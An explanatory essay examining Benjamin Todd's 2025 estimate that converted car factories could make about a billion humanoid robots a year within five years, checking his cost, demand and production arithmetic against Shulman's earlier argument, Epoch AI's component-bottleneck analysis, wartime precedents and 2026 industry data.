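# Benjamin Todd's 2025 estimate of how quickly robot production could scale up

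## What did Todd estimate, and under what assumptions?

In the short essay *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd roughly estimates how fast the world could manufacture robots once they can do the physical jobs people do now. His main conclusion is that converted car factories might produce about a billion robots a year within five years, and that each robot would eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run. He adds that the scale-up could take much longer.

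According to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*, Todd is president and cofounder of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. After ten years as its chief executive, he turned mainly to writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the cognitive work humans do. He published the essay on Substack on 12 January 2025 and shared it on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. 80,000 Hours later republished it, noting that he wrote it in a personal capacity.

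Todd acknowledges that his estimate is tentative and asks readers who know about manufacturing how feasible the central step would be. One reader replied under the Substack post that production is rarely limited by factories, and is instead held up by the flow of parts through several tiers of suppliers and the slow calibration of a machine with many joints. That reader guessed, without giving a calculation, that going from laboratory to mass production would take 20 years, which is close to the 17 years Todd gives for the case where car factories don't help. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (2025) nonetheless cites the essay for estimates in its study of how robots and factories might build ever more robots and factories.

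### The premise

Todd writes that robots in early 2025 "barely have the dexterity of a toddler". Todd asks what would happen if their algorithms and hardware improved enough for them to handle many physical human jobs. The five years start when robots "can truly substitute for human jobs", whenever that happens, so the essay does not forecast a billion robots a year by 2030. About when such robots will arrive, Todd says only that algorithmic progress could accelerate and bring them sooner than most people expect.

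Todd assumes humanoid robots, roughly human in shape and size, though he doubts that designers will stick to that form. He starts from a price of about $100,000 per robot and production of perhaps 10,000 a year. He calls the results order-of-magnitude estimates, so a figure of one billion is compatible with a true value of 400 million or 2 billion.

The essay's least realistic assumption is probably that robots suddenly go from nearly useless to as good as a human worker, and industry then reacts. Todd conceded this in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, which came out on 15 August 2025, though a remark in it suggests that he recorded it in March. According to the transcript, he said that the post had imagined a sudden transition in which humanoid robots start working, and that the real change will be more gradual, at least for a while.

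Gradual improvement in robots could raise or lower the estimate. Companies would already be making and selling many robots before they could fully replace a worker, so the scale-up to a billion would start from a higher base. But there would also be no single moment when every car maker had an overwhelming reason to retool.

### The estimates

The table lists what Todd concluded. The derivations come later.

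| What Todd estimated | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of making one robot | About $10,000 after a thousandfold rise in production; plausibly about $2,000 in the long run |
| Cost of running one robot for an hour | Eventually under $1, plausibly under $0.20 |
| Demand | About 1 billion robots a year, later perhaps 10 billion a year |
| Time to about 1 billion robots a year with converted car factories | Perhaps under five years |
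| Time to 1 billion robots a year without them | About 17 years, if annual production doubles every year from 10,000 |
| Speed-up with help from superintelligence | 2 to 10 times faster than past industrial scale-ups |

Todd's five-year and 17-year figures don't account for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He adds its effect afterwards as a separate guess.

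The production and cost estimates in the table depend on each other, because mass production makes robots cheaper and lower prices create the demand that justifies mass production. Todd assumes that the first capable robots would be worth so much to employers that manufacturers would have "massive economic incentives" to switch to making them. If that initial demand were weak, both the production and cost estimates would be too optimistic.

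Todd has since widened the range for the conversion scenario, and his old central figure is now the top of it. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* (80,000 Hours, 2026), he writes that converted car factories could possibly make 100 million to one billion human-sized robots a year, and refers readers back to the Substack essay.

### Todd's own caveats

Most of the essay's reservations concern demand. Early robots will probably perform poorly, which would reduce demand, although Todd points out that plenty of work, such as moving goods in a warehouse, doesn't require human dexterity. Institutions in some fields may require robots to outperform people before allowing them, as they already do with self-driving cars, which could limit demand for some more years. A massive public backlash could also lead to bans on robots in many uses.

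Poor early performance is a slightly odd caveat, because the five years begin only once robots can substitute for workers, so clumsy robots would just delay the start. Safety standards and backlash could still slow the scale-up after robots have become fully capable, and the calculations don't allow for either. Todd went further on the podcast than in the essay, saying he expected some kind of huge backlash once people lose jobs on a large scale, though he found its outcome hard to predict. He weighed this against the price gap, since a household that now pays a cleaner $20 an hour would be choosing between that and a robot at 50 cents an hour.

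On the supply side, Todd worries that some other input might run short, "such as a particular type of sensor". He also notes that once manufacturers have used up the existing industrial base, they would have to build new factories, which could take significantly longer. The essay gives the worry about inputs only one sentence, but it threatens the five-year figure more directly than the doubts about demand do, because a shortage of one component can stop a car plant from assembling robots however many people want to buy them.

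### Where the idea comes from

Todd doesn't present the argument as new. When he shared the essay on LessWrong, he said that it offered little to anyone who had followed Carl Shulman for years, and that he wanted to provide a reference article. Shulman is an independent researcher who has been thinking about the effects of cheap human-level AI for about 20 years, according to host Rob Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Shulman laid out the car-industry argument in June 2023, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*.

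By that point in the conversation, Shulman has supposed that AI systems already do the work of hundreds of millions of researchers, all of it on computers. He is trying to explain how that could lead to physical production. The existing robot industry is too small to contribute much. It makes hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, the better ones cost around $50,000, and its total revenue is in the tens of billions of dollars. The car industry produces over 60 million cars a year and takes in over $2 trillion, so one obvious step is to convert car production to robots. Shulman cites the Second World War, when American industry switched from civilian to military goods over several years without superhuman management.

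He then estimates that if the car industry made the same mass of robots as it now makes of cars, it could produce a billion human-sized robots a year. This is consistent with the weights Todd later used, 1,500 kg for a car and 80 kg for a robot, which make 60 million cars as heavy as about 1.1 billion robots. However, the estimate allows for almost no losses in conversion. Todd assumes that conversion is only 50% efficient, but he starts from a larger industry of 90 million cars a year, so he reaches nearly the same number.

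Mass is a crude measure of what a factory can do, as Shulman partly acknowledges. He says a kilogram of car is worth somewhat less than a kilogram of high-end robot, which suggests that the robot takes more work per kilogram. He responds that AI would remove most of the wage bill, because manufacturing wages pay mostly for skill and education, and much less for physical movement. He also thinks hands are probably the scarcest robot part. Manufacturers make them only in very small runs, partly because the software to control them hasn't existed, and he expects much larger runs once it does.

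Until then, Shulman would have people do the work under AI direction. An AI could watch and listen through a worker's smartphone and headset and explain each step, so that someone with no training in the trade could do skilled construction or assembly. Such a system could direct billions of human hands while the first waves of robots are being built. Shulman then imagines a robot industry ten times the size of today's car industry, or about a third of the present economy by his estimate, making 10 billion humanoid robots a year. Todd's higher demand figure is also 10 billion.

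Todd kept Shulman's wartime precedent and his comparison by mass, but changed the assumptions. In Shulman's version, AI directs the whole conversion and already understands every part of the process. Todd added the five-year figure himself, and he assumed no speed-up from AI or robot labour. This makes his claim more cautious than Shulman's and easier to test against industrial history. Shulman went on to argue that the robot population could soon double in less than a year.

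### Annual production, the stock of robots and doubling times

Todd's figure of a billion robots a year refers to annual production, which estimates in this field often confuse with the stock, the number of robots in use at a given moment. His cost calculation assumes that each robot works for three years. If factories kept making a billion a year, the stock would therefore level off at 3 billion, at which point all new robots would replace worn-out ones. At 10 billion a year, the stock would level off at 30 billion, or between three and four robots for every person alive today.

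Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, and for steady growth it follows from the yearly growth factor. If production multiplies by *g* each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

Twofold growth a year gives a doubling time of 12 months. Growth of 30% a year (*g* = 1.3), which Todd says many large companies have sustained, gives about 32 months. Tenfold growth a year gives 3.6 months.

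Todd gives no headline doubling time, but his figures imply one. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 1 billion is a 100,000-fold increase, or about 16.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, this takes about 17 years, as the table shows. Doing it in five years requires annual production to grow tenfold every year, doubling every 3.6 months on average. Actual growth would be less even, because a converted plant adds its output in one large step.

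On the five-year path, annual production would rise from 10,000 robots to 100,000, then 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion. After four years the world would be making about as many robots as it now makes cars, and output would still have to grow tenfold in the fifth year. About nine tenths of all the robots built since the start would be made in that year.

The stock of robots lags behind production, and would be about 1.1 billion at the end of year five. If annual production then stayed flat at 1 billion, the stock would still nearly double to 2.1 billion in year six, then reach 3 billion in year seven and stop growing. It therefore matters whether a doubling time refers to production or the stock. Shulman's refers to the whole stock of robots, computers and factories.

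The exact starting point makes little difference. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI, in *How fast could robot production scale up*, estimated that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025, against the 10,000 that Todd assumed. Starting from 16,000 lengthens the required doubling time only from 3.6 to 3.8 months. A gradual transition of the kind Todd described on the podcast would make more of a difference. If production had already reached 1 million a year by the time robots could fully replace workers, it would need to grow by a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, to reach a billion. Doing that in five years would require annual production to double every six months. Epoch AI estimates that humanoid production grew at that pace in 2025, though from a base so small that a handful of new assembly lines could double it.

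## How cheap could robots become, and how many would be wanted?

Todd's cost estimate relies on a learning curve, a common pattern in manufacturing where unit cost tends to fall by a roughly fixed percentage each time production doubles. He uses 20% for robots because it is around the middle of the 5% to 40% range for other industries. Solar power also became about 20% cheaper with each doubling.

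### The cost of making a robot

From Todd's starting point of $100,000 a robot and 10,000 robots a year, a thousandfold rise in production is about ten doublings, so the new cost is

$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700

Todd rounds this to $10,000, about what it costs to manufacture a car. But a thousandfold rise in production only brings output to 10 million robots a year. His production scenario reaches a billion a year, a hundred times as many, and if costs kept falling at the same 20% rate, each robot would cost about $2,500.

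He gets a similar long-run figure by comparing materials. He estimates that a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, so it might eventually cost a tenth as much, or $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine motor control stay hard to make. The weights he gives (80 kg for a humanoid and 1,500 kg for a car) put the ratio closer to a twentieth, so his estimate allows more for complexity than the doubling suggests. It works out to $25 per kilogram of robot, compared with about $7 per kilogram of car.

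The two methods agree only because Todd chose a 20% learning rate. After ten doublings, the robot would cost about $60,000 with a 5% rate and $600 with a 40% rate. At a billion robots a year, the same rates give $43,000 and about $20. The metal in a humanoid would cost more than $20, so a fast learning curve would have to flatten out at some point, and the materials estimate is a rough guess at the cost where that would happen.

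Researchers normally fit learning curves to cumulative output, meaning everything an industry has ever made, but Todd uses annual production. The choice makes little difference during a fast scale-up, when most of the robots ever built come from the latest year. It matters more once annual production levels off, because cumulative output keeps growing and costs should keep falling.

*The industrial explosion* offers some evidence on which rate to expect. It lists how many doublings of production it takes to halve costs in different sectors, drawing mostly on two academic studies. The last two columns below convert those figures into learning rates and apply them to Todd's $100,000 robot.

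| Sector | Doublings to halve the cost | Fall per doubling | Robot cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | $100–$50,000 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | $100–$6,300 |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | $3,100–$50,000 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | $3,100–$25,000 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | $3,100–$50,000 |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | $9,900 |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | $100 |

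Todd's rate is almost the same as the whole economy's, and slower than any in the hardware row, which is arguably the closest match. The robot row deserves little weight because it comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data, and Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy data for robots.

Unitree, one of the largest Chinese makers of humanoids, now offers a small real-world test. Its average cost of making a humanoid fell from 73,200 yuan in 2023 to 62,200 yuan (about $9,000) by the third quarter of 2025, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). But 2024 is a better starting point, because the company sold only five humanoids in 2023 and 410 in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. Unitree's accounts imply an average cost of about 82,000 yuan in 2024. The company sold 5,632 humanoids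 from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), so it sold about 5,200 in 2025.

Unitree's cost fell by about a quarter while its sales grew nearly thirteenfold, or 3.7 doublings. That is a fall of only 7% or 8% per doubling, near the bottom of Todd's range. Even this may overstate the decline, because Unitree's later sales included more of a smaller, cheaper model. Data from one company over roughly one year can't establish the learning rate, but they don't support the faster rates in the table.

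On the other hand, $9,000 is already less than the $10,000 that Todd expected at 10 million robots a year, and Unitree reached that figure with a few thousand. It made its robots smaller, and it developed and made over 90% of its core components itself, which together explain part of the low figure. Guo Tao, a researcher quoted by China Daily, says Chinese manufacturers can also buy more than half of a humanoid's core components from existing electric-vehicle suppliers. Todd's $100,000 therefore looks too high as a starting cost for humanoids in general. It is much less clear how much a humanoid that can do a person's job will cost, since nobody sells one yet.

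### Prices and targets in 2026

Unitree's prices have fallen much faster than its costs. Its average humanoid sold for about 593,000 yuan in 2023 and 167,600 yuan in the first nine months of 2025, which KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* converts to $24,293. Much of the drop came from thinner margins and smaller robots, so a learning curve fitted to these prices would overestimate how quickly manufacturing is improving.

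In June 2026 Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). The R1 is 1.23 metres tall and weighs about 27 kg, according to *宇树宣布大降价，开放现货销售！* (2026), a report on the cut by the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Even after the cut, its price is about $160 per kilogram, more than six times Todd's long-run cost.

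Figures for larger or more capable robots are often targets or companies' own claims. The chief executive of EngineAI, a robot maker in Shenzhen, says a humanoid that can do practical work now costs under 100,000 yuan, down from more than a million three years ago (TechNode, *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000*, 2026). Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus (Binder, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). But Elon Musk doesn't expect to build a useful Optimus at scale until the last quarter of 2027, and hasn't said how many will be built (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026).

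| Robot | Figure | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1, 1.23 m tall | 29,900 yuan (about $4,300) | Starting price |
| Unitree G1, child-sized | About $13,500 | Price charged |
| Astribot T1, industrial | 89,900 yuan (about $13,000) | Starting price |
| Leju Kuavo series | 308,100 yuan (about $45,000) | Average price charged in 2025 |
| EngineAI, general-purpose | Under 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) | Cost claimed by the company |
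| Tesla Optimus, full-size | $20,000 | Reported target |

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars at car-industry volumes. That is several times the cost on Todd's curve, which is about $5,000 at 90 million robots a year. Even at the higher cost, robots would be much cheaper than workers in rich countries, as the hourly figures show.

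### The cost of an hour's work

Todd assumes a robot works 24 hours a day for three years, or 26,280 hours. He sets yearly maintenance at 33% of the purchase price, so three years of maintenance costs about as much as the robot itself. For electricity, he uses Optimus's consumption of about 0.3 kW and a US price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

| Cost per hour | $10,000 robot | $2,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
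| Hardware | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Maintenance | $0.38 | $0.08 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| AI, after six years of falling costs | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | $0.80 | $0.20 |

Without the AI, the cheaper robot costs about $0.18 an hour. At first, the AI would cost far more than everything else. Todd estimates that a person can take in or produce about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, and he multiplies this by ten to allow for video and checking. That makes 180,000 tokens an hour, which would have cost about $10 on o1, OpenAI's most expensive model when he wrote. He assumes algorithms become three times more efficient each year, so the cost drops to $3.33 after one year, $0.37 after three and just over $0.01 after six.

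On this schedule, the $10,000 robot wouldn't cost less than $1 an hour until the fourth year. The threefold gains also apply to a fixed level of ability. If controlling a robot well takes a much more expensive model than o1, AI costs would start higher, though a model that costs ten times as much would delay the result by only about two years.

Electricity could also become more expensive, as Todd said in *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast (the interview discussed earlier under another title). Three billion robots drawing 0.3 kW around the clock would use about 7,900 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of what the world now generates. But even if the price of electricity tripled, each robot would cost only six cents more an hour to run.

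The three-year lifetime is a much shakier assumption. If robots lasted only one year, a $10,000 robot would cost $1.14 an hour in hardware alone and a $2,000 one would cost 23 cents, so neither of Todd's headline figures would hold. One commenter on Todd's LessWrong post suggested that early robots might wear out after a year.

Maintenance costs are also uncertain. Another commenter pointed out that technicians often have to fly in to service today's factory machines. Todd replied that a robot with a three-year life shouldn't need a huge amount of maintenance, and that repairs that extended its life would lower the hardware cost per hour. He expected robot repair shops to become as common as car repair shops, and guessed that a year's maintenance on a car costs under 10% of its price.

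A commenter replied by comparing the robot with a car. An average American drives 45,000 miles in three years, but a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million in that time. It might go through two engines and three transmissions, if it could be kept running at all. The commenter concluded that the robot would need about 22 times as much maintenance as an ordinary car, costing perhaps 220% of the robot's purchase price. If that amount were charged every year, a $10,000 robot would cost about $2.90 an hour, excluding AI.

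Evidence from factories can't yet settle whether robots will last the three years Todd assumes. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that Agility Robotics' Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours across all customer sites. Two and a half robots would work about that many hours in Todd's three years. The article also describes an AGIBOT G2 that ran for 140 hours without a break on an electronics production line, with a 99.9% success rate. That is impressive for a robot in 2026, but 140 hours is about half a percent of the lifetime Todd assumes.

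Most humanoids' batteries also last only a few hours, and the manufacturer UBTech says they are half as efficient as people, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*. At half a person's speed, a robot that costs 80 cents an hour does a person's hour of work for $1.60. The difference would hardly matter to owners in rich countries, but it matters more in places where people earn a dollar or two an hour, and many of the world's physical workers live in them.

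### How many robots people would buy

Even Todd's $100,000 robot would cost only $3.81 an hour in hardware. Maintenance and electricity bring this to about $7.60, and AI at its initial $10 an hour brings the total to less than $18. US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, according to *The industrial explosion*, so a robot that could do their work would be competitive even before prices fell. But for now, robots' limited abilities hold down demand far more than their price does. Sales are still tiny, and Epoch AI found that most demand came from research and marketing because most humanoids can't do much useful work.

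Todd briefly argues that demand could reach a billion robots a year, because billions of people do physical jobs, robots would eventually be cheaper than human workers, and they could take on work that is too dull or dangerous for people.

Making a billion robots a year, each lasting three years, would keep three billion in use. A robot that works around the clock puts in 168 hours a week, about as many as four full-time workers, so together they could supply the hours of more than 12 billion people. Fewer than 500 million robots working at human speed could replace two billion physical workers, and replacing those robots every three years would take about 160 million a year. At half human speed, it would take about 320 million a year. Demand for a billion a year therefore depends on robots doing a great deal of work that nobody does now, or on many of them standing idle for much of the day,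 as household robots probably would. Idle robots cost more per useful hour if they age even when unused. A $10,000 household robot that works two hours a day for three years costs about $4.60 an hour in hardware, still well below a cleaner's wage.

Buying a billion robots a year at $10,000 each would cost $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of world output. At $2,500 each, they would cost $2.5 trillion, not much more than the car industry's revenue, so Todd's demand figure is more plausible if costs keep falling beyond his first ten doublings.

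Todd's figure of 10 billion robots a year is more speculative. He imagines several robots for each person, perhaps mostly in mining, construction and factories, even if human supervision remains an important bottleneck. He thinks the numbers could keep growing if AI could direct the robots by itself. At $2,000 each, 10 billion robots would cost $20 trillion a year, which today's economy could hardly afford, so robots would first have to make the economy much larger.

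On the podcast, Todd said his very rough impression was that algorithms hold robots back more than hardware does, partly because training data for physical tasks is expensive to collect. He added that hands are still hard to build, since holding an egg without crushing it takes fine pressure sensors as well as precise motors. If he's right about algorithms, a software advance could suddenly raise demand, leaving manufacturers little time to prepare.

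Safety requirements could slow demand even for robots that work well. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that Digit has had to stay in partly separated areas of Amazon warehouses, which limits it to jobs that a company can arrange away from people. On the podcast, Todd worried that someone could hack a household robot and use it to kidnap its owner at night. He thought this risk might simply make people take cybersecurity more seriously, and pointed out that human cleaners sometimes steal. He also thought people had become used to self-driving cars fairly quickly.

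Todd expects concerns like these to greatly slow the adoption of AI and robots in many jobs, but he doubts that resistance would last 20 years if some countries automated and pulled ahead. He said it might last only a couple of years, although he didn't rule out governments around the world agreeing to hold back. Adoption would probably come sooner in mines and oil wells, where robots would spare people dangerous work, than in homes. The market would still be large without homes and ordinary workplaces, but it would be hard to reach a billion robots a year.

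## Could converted car factories make a billion robots a year within five years?

Even if people wanted a billion robots a year, somebody would have to make them. Todd bases his estimate on the weight of the world's cars. Manufacturers make about 90 million a year, which at 1,500 kg each comes to 135 billion kg. He assumes that half of this capacity would survive a switch to robots weighing 80 kg, so

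90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

He rounds this to a billion. The weights only give a level of output, so the claim that car makers could reach it "perhaps in under five years" is a separate judgement. Todd's main support for it is that car makers switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. Like Todd, Epoch AI assumes that people run the build-out.

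### What the weights leave out

Comparing cars and robots by mass gives decent evidence about materials, but much weaker evidence about the work of making them. Car makers and their suppliers already shape and ship 135 billion kg of mostly metal and plastic a year, and 840 million robots would weigh half as much. But a lot of a car's weight is in large, simple pieces, such as body panels that a press stamps out in seconds, while a humanoid has motors, gears and wiring in every limb. On Todd's numbers, a plant would make about nine robots in place of each car. Epoch AI counts 20 to 40 reducers (precision gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb) in a typical humanoid, so the plant would have to fit about 190 to 370 of them in the time it used to take to finish one car.

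One LessWrong commenter said Todd's estimate needed a large adjustment because a robot has more motors and joints than a car. Todd agreed that he should have included another factor of two for the extra processing, though he understood that lighter parts make the work easier. The commenter also pointed out that people would still want cars. Todd replied that converting half the factories would still give half a billion robots a year, which hardly changes an order-of-magnitude estimate. That's fair for either correction alone, but together they reduce the estimate from 840 million robots a year to 210 million.

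Floor space gives an independent check on Todd's figure. Epoch AI estimates annual output per square foot at about 0.1 vehicles for car plants and about 0.09 robots for a humanoid factory. At those rates, the plants that make 90 million cars a year cover about 900 million square feet and would produce about 80 million robots a year, about a tenth of Todd's figure. Epoch AI doesn't make this calculation itself.

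Even the 0.09 figure is based on a production target rather than measured output. It comes from RoboFab, Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot factory, which makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year. Agility's target is 10,000, and Epoch AI assumes the factory will reach 60% of that. If converted car plants made only as many robots per square foot as RoboFab does now, they would produce 2 to 6 million a year.

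Density could also be well above 0.09. Weak demand has given companies little reason to invest in highly automated humanoid lines. A standing humanoid takes up less than a tenth of the floor space of a car, so workstations could be much closer together. Robots wouldn't need a car plant's huge press and paint shops, and some plants could add a night shift. To reach Todd's figure, these changes would together have to raise density about tenfold while leaving room to calibrate and test each robot. That may be possible, but no factory has done it. The range Todd gave in 2026, from 100 million to one billion a year, covers most of the gap between the two methods.

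### Converting the buildings

Preparing the buildings would take much less than five years. Epoch AI estimates that fully retooling a US assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant from combustion-engine to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Building a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries. In China it usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 if cost isn't a constraint, and Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months.

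Conversion would therefore save the most time in the West. But Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and they are in the same industrial clusters as their suppliers and customers. Western car makers could retool their plants within a year and still have to get many of the parts from China.

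Finding enough workers looks manageable, at least in the early stages. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet of factory space, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 line workers, most of whom wouldn't need advanced skills. At the same ratios, making a billion robots a year would take 4 to 12 million line workers and 11 billion square feet, about twelve times the floor space of today's car plants.

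### Reducers, sensors and batteries

Parts are a bigger problem than buildings. Epoch AI calculated how many humanoids the world's current output of each component could support if all of it went into robots. The last column below compares each limit with a billion robots a year.

| Component | Humanoids a year from current output | Increase needed for a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 2,000-fold |
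| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 2,000-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1,000-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 800-fold |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 800-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 670-fold |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million | 400-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 270-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 220-fold |

Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which are used in load-bearing joints such as thighs. Epoch AI assumes each humanoid needs six. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, and each robot needs four. Either supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is 30 times the output of 2025, so reducers aren't limiting production yet, but a billion robots would need six billion planetary reducers alone.

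Other industries will still need their share of parts, which makes the true ceilings lower than these estimates. But public data probably miss some production of motors, screws and sensors, which could make the ceilings for those parts higher. Todd's worry about "a particular type of sensor" seems right for torque sensors but not for cameras. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, though that is only seven for each of a billion robots.

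Better hands would make the shortage worse. Epoch AI assumes a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands, while Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. If the rest of the industry used similar hands, each robot might need three times as many reducers or more. Warehouse and light factory work doesn't require such hands, and the company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. But Todd's robots are supposed to do most of the physical work people do, much of which is fiddly.

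Reducer makers can expand because they work to tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres of chip-making, and don't need clean rooms. Epoch AI expects their output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. It considers a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a sudden, very large rise in demand, such as from wartime orders or the arrival of robots that can replace workers. That would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Todd's billion a year would require 67 to 200 times that output.

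In a comment on Todd's Substack post, the reader who guessed 20 years argued that cars were the wrong comparison. The reader described an electric car as roughly a skateboard with seats, which tolerates a lot of error, and a humanoid as more like a surgical robot or a chip-making chamber, which costs about $3 million and is still built by hand. On LessWrong, a commenter answered a similar doubt by listing what cars and humanoids share, including batteries, chips, motors and sensors. The commenter also thought robots for factories and building sites could be quite crude, perhaps taking twice as long over some tasks.

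Production since then partly supports the LessWrong commenter. Chinese companies now make tens of thousands of humanoids a year, for a tiny fraction of $3 million each. But these robots are much simpler than the machines with 240 degrees of freedom that the Substack reader had in mind, and nobody has shown that they can replace most workers.

Lithium is probably less of a problem than Todd was told. He passed on a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production. Todd's power figure for Optimus is 0.3 kW, so a robot would need 2.4 kWh for an eight-hour shift. A billion robots would need 2.4 billion kWh of batteries, and Epoch AI puts world battery output at 2 billion kWh a year. Battery makers would therefore have to slightly more than double production to supply the robots as well as their existing customers, or more than triple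 it if each robot also needed a spare pack to work around the clock. If lithium use rises in line with battery capacity, the tenfold claim implies about 20 kWh per robot, enough for nearly three days without charging. Converting car plants would also free up the batteries they now put into electric cars.

### How fast has production grown before?

Going from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years means tenfold growth every year. The table compares this with two growth rates from Todd and with the rates in Epoch AI's list of industries that went through a demand shock. The last column applies each rate to Todd's starting point.

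| Case | Yearly growth before the shock | Yearly growth after it | Years from 10,000 to a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many large companies (Todd) | | 1.3× | 44 |
| Small first-person-view drones, worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 41 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× | 22 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 18 |
| Tesla cars in many years (Todd) | | 2× | 17 |
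| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 11 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 7.7 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 7.5 |
| Todd's five-year path | | 10× | 5 |

None of these industries grew fast enough. Synthetic rubber came closest, but it started from almost nothing and took four years to build even with massive government funding.

When Todd shared the essay on LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that, from a quick search, wartime production of combat aircraft seemed to have grown about tenfold in one or two years early in the war and then roughly doubled each year. He suggested that robot production might grow tenfold a year for a couple of years, and tentatively estimated that it would reach a billion a year in five years. But two tenfold years followed by yearly doubling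 would take about 12 years to reach a billion. Todd replied that early profit margins of 90% to 99% would create huge incentives, though he thought incentives and coordination were probably stronger in the war. He conceded that tenfold growth for five years was a lot, and that wartime production hadn't grown quite that fast.

### Epoch AI's scenario for 2030

In a report for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière use the same precedents differently, to estimate how much each shock sped up growth that was already under way. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They then imagine a shock at the end of 2027.

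Denain and Rivière have to decide how fast humanoid production would be growing by then. It doubled about every six months up to 2025, and continuing that trend would give 75 million humanoids in 2031. They don't trust that projection, because production started from a tiny base and humanoids have few practical uses. They put more weight on the growth of four-legged robots, which customers use for inspection and security. Companies made about 81,000 of those in 2025, and production was doubling every ten months. Production of robotic arms, a mature product, doubles about every eight years.

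So they slow the growth of humanoid production to a doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, which gives about 200,000 humanoids a year when the shock arrives. Speeding this growth up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 makes it 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year, and production reaches roughly 10 to 30 million a year after three years.

Epoch AI's final ranges are lower because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, and the shortage of reducers would only start to ease after the first year or so. It considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time. Making more than 15 million a year would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

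These ranges cover three years after the shock, while Todd allows five, so they don't directly contradict him. Two more years of 3.5- to 5.5-fold growth would turn 5 to 10 million into roughly 60 to 300 million by the end of 2032. To reach a billion by then, production would have to grow 10- to 14-fold in each of those two years, even with a starting point 20 times higher than Todd's.

Converting car factories to make robots may go faster or slower than the precedents suggest. Robots that could replace a large share of manual workers might be worth far more than any wartime product, so companies would raise more capital and work harder to fix each shortage. But a government at war can order whole industries to switch, and few car makers would stop making cars just because robots looked more profitable, at least at first.

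### Production in 2026

So far, production is at least keeping up with Epoch AI's path. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to over 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The third-quarter pace is equivalent to 64,000 a year. To reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, manufacturers would need to double output about every ten months, which is slower than their recent growth.

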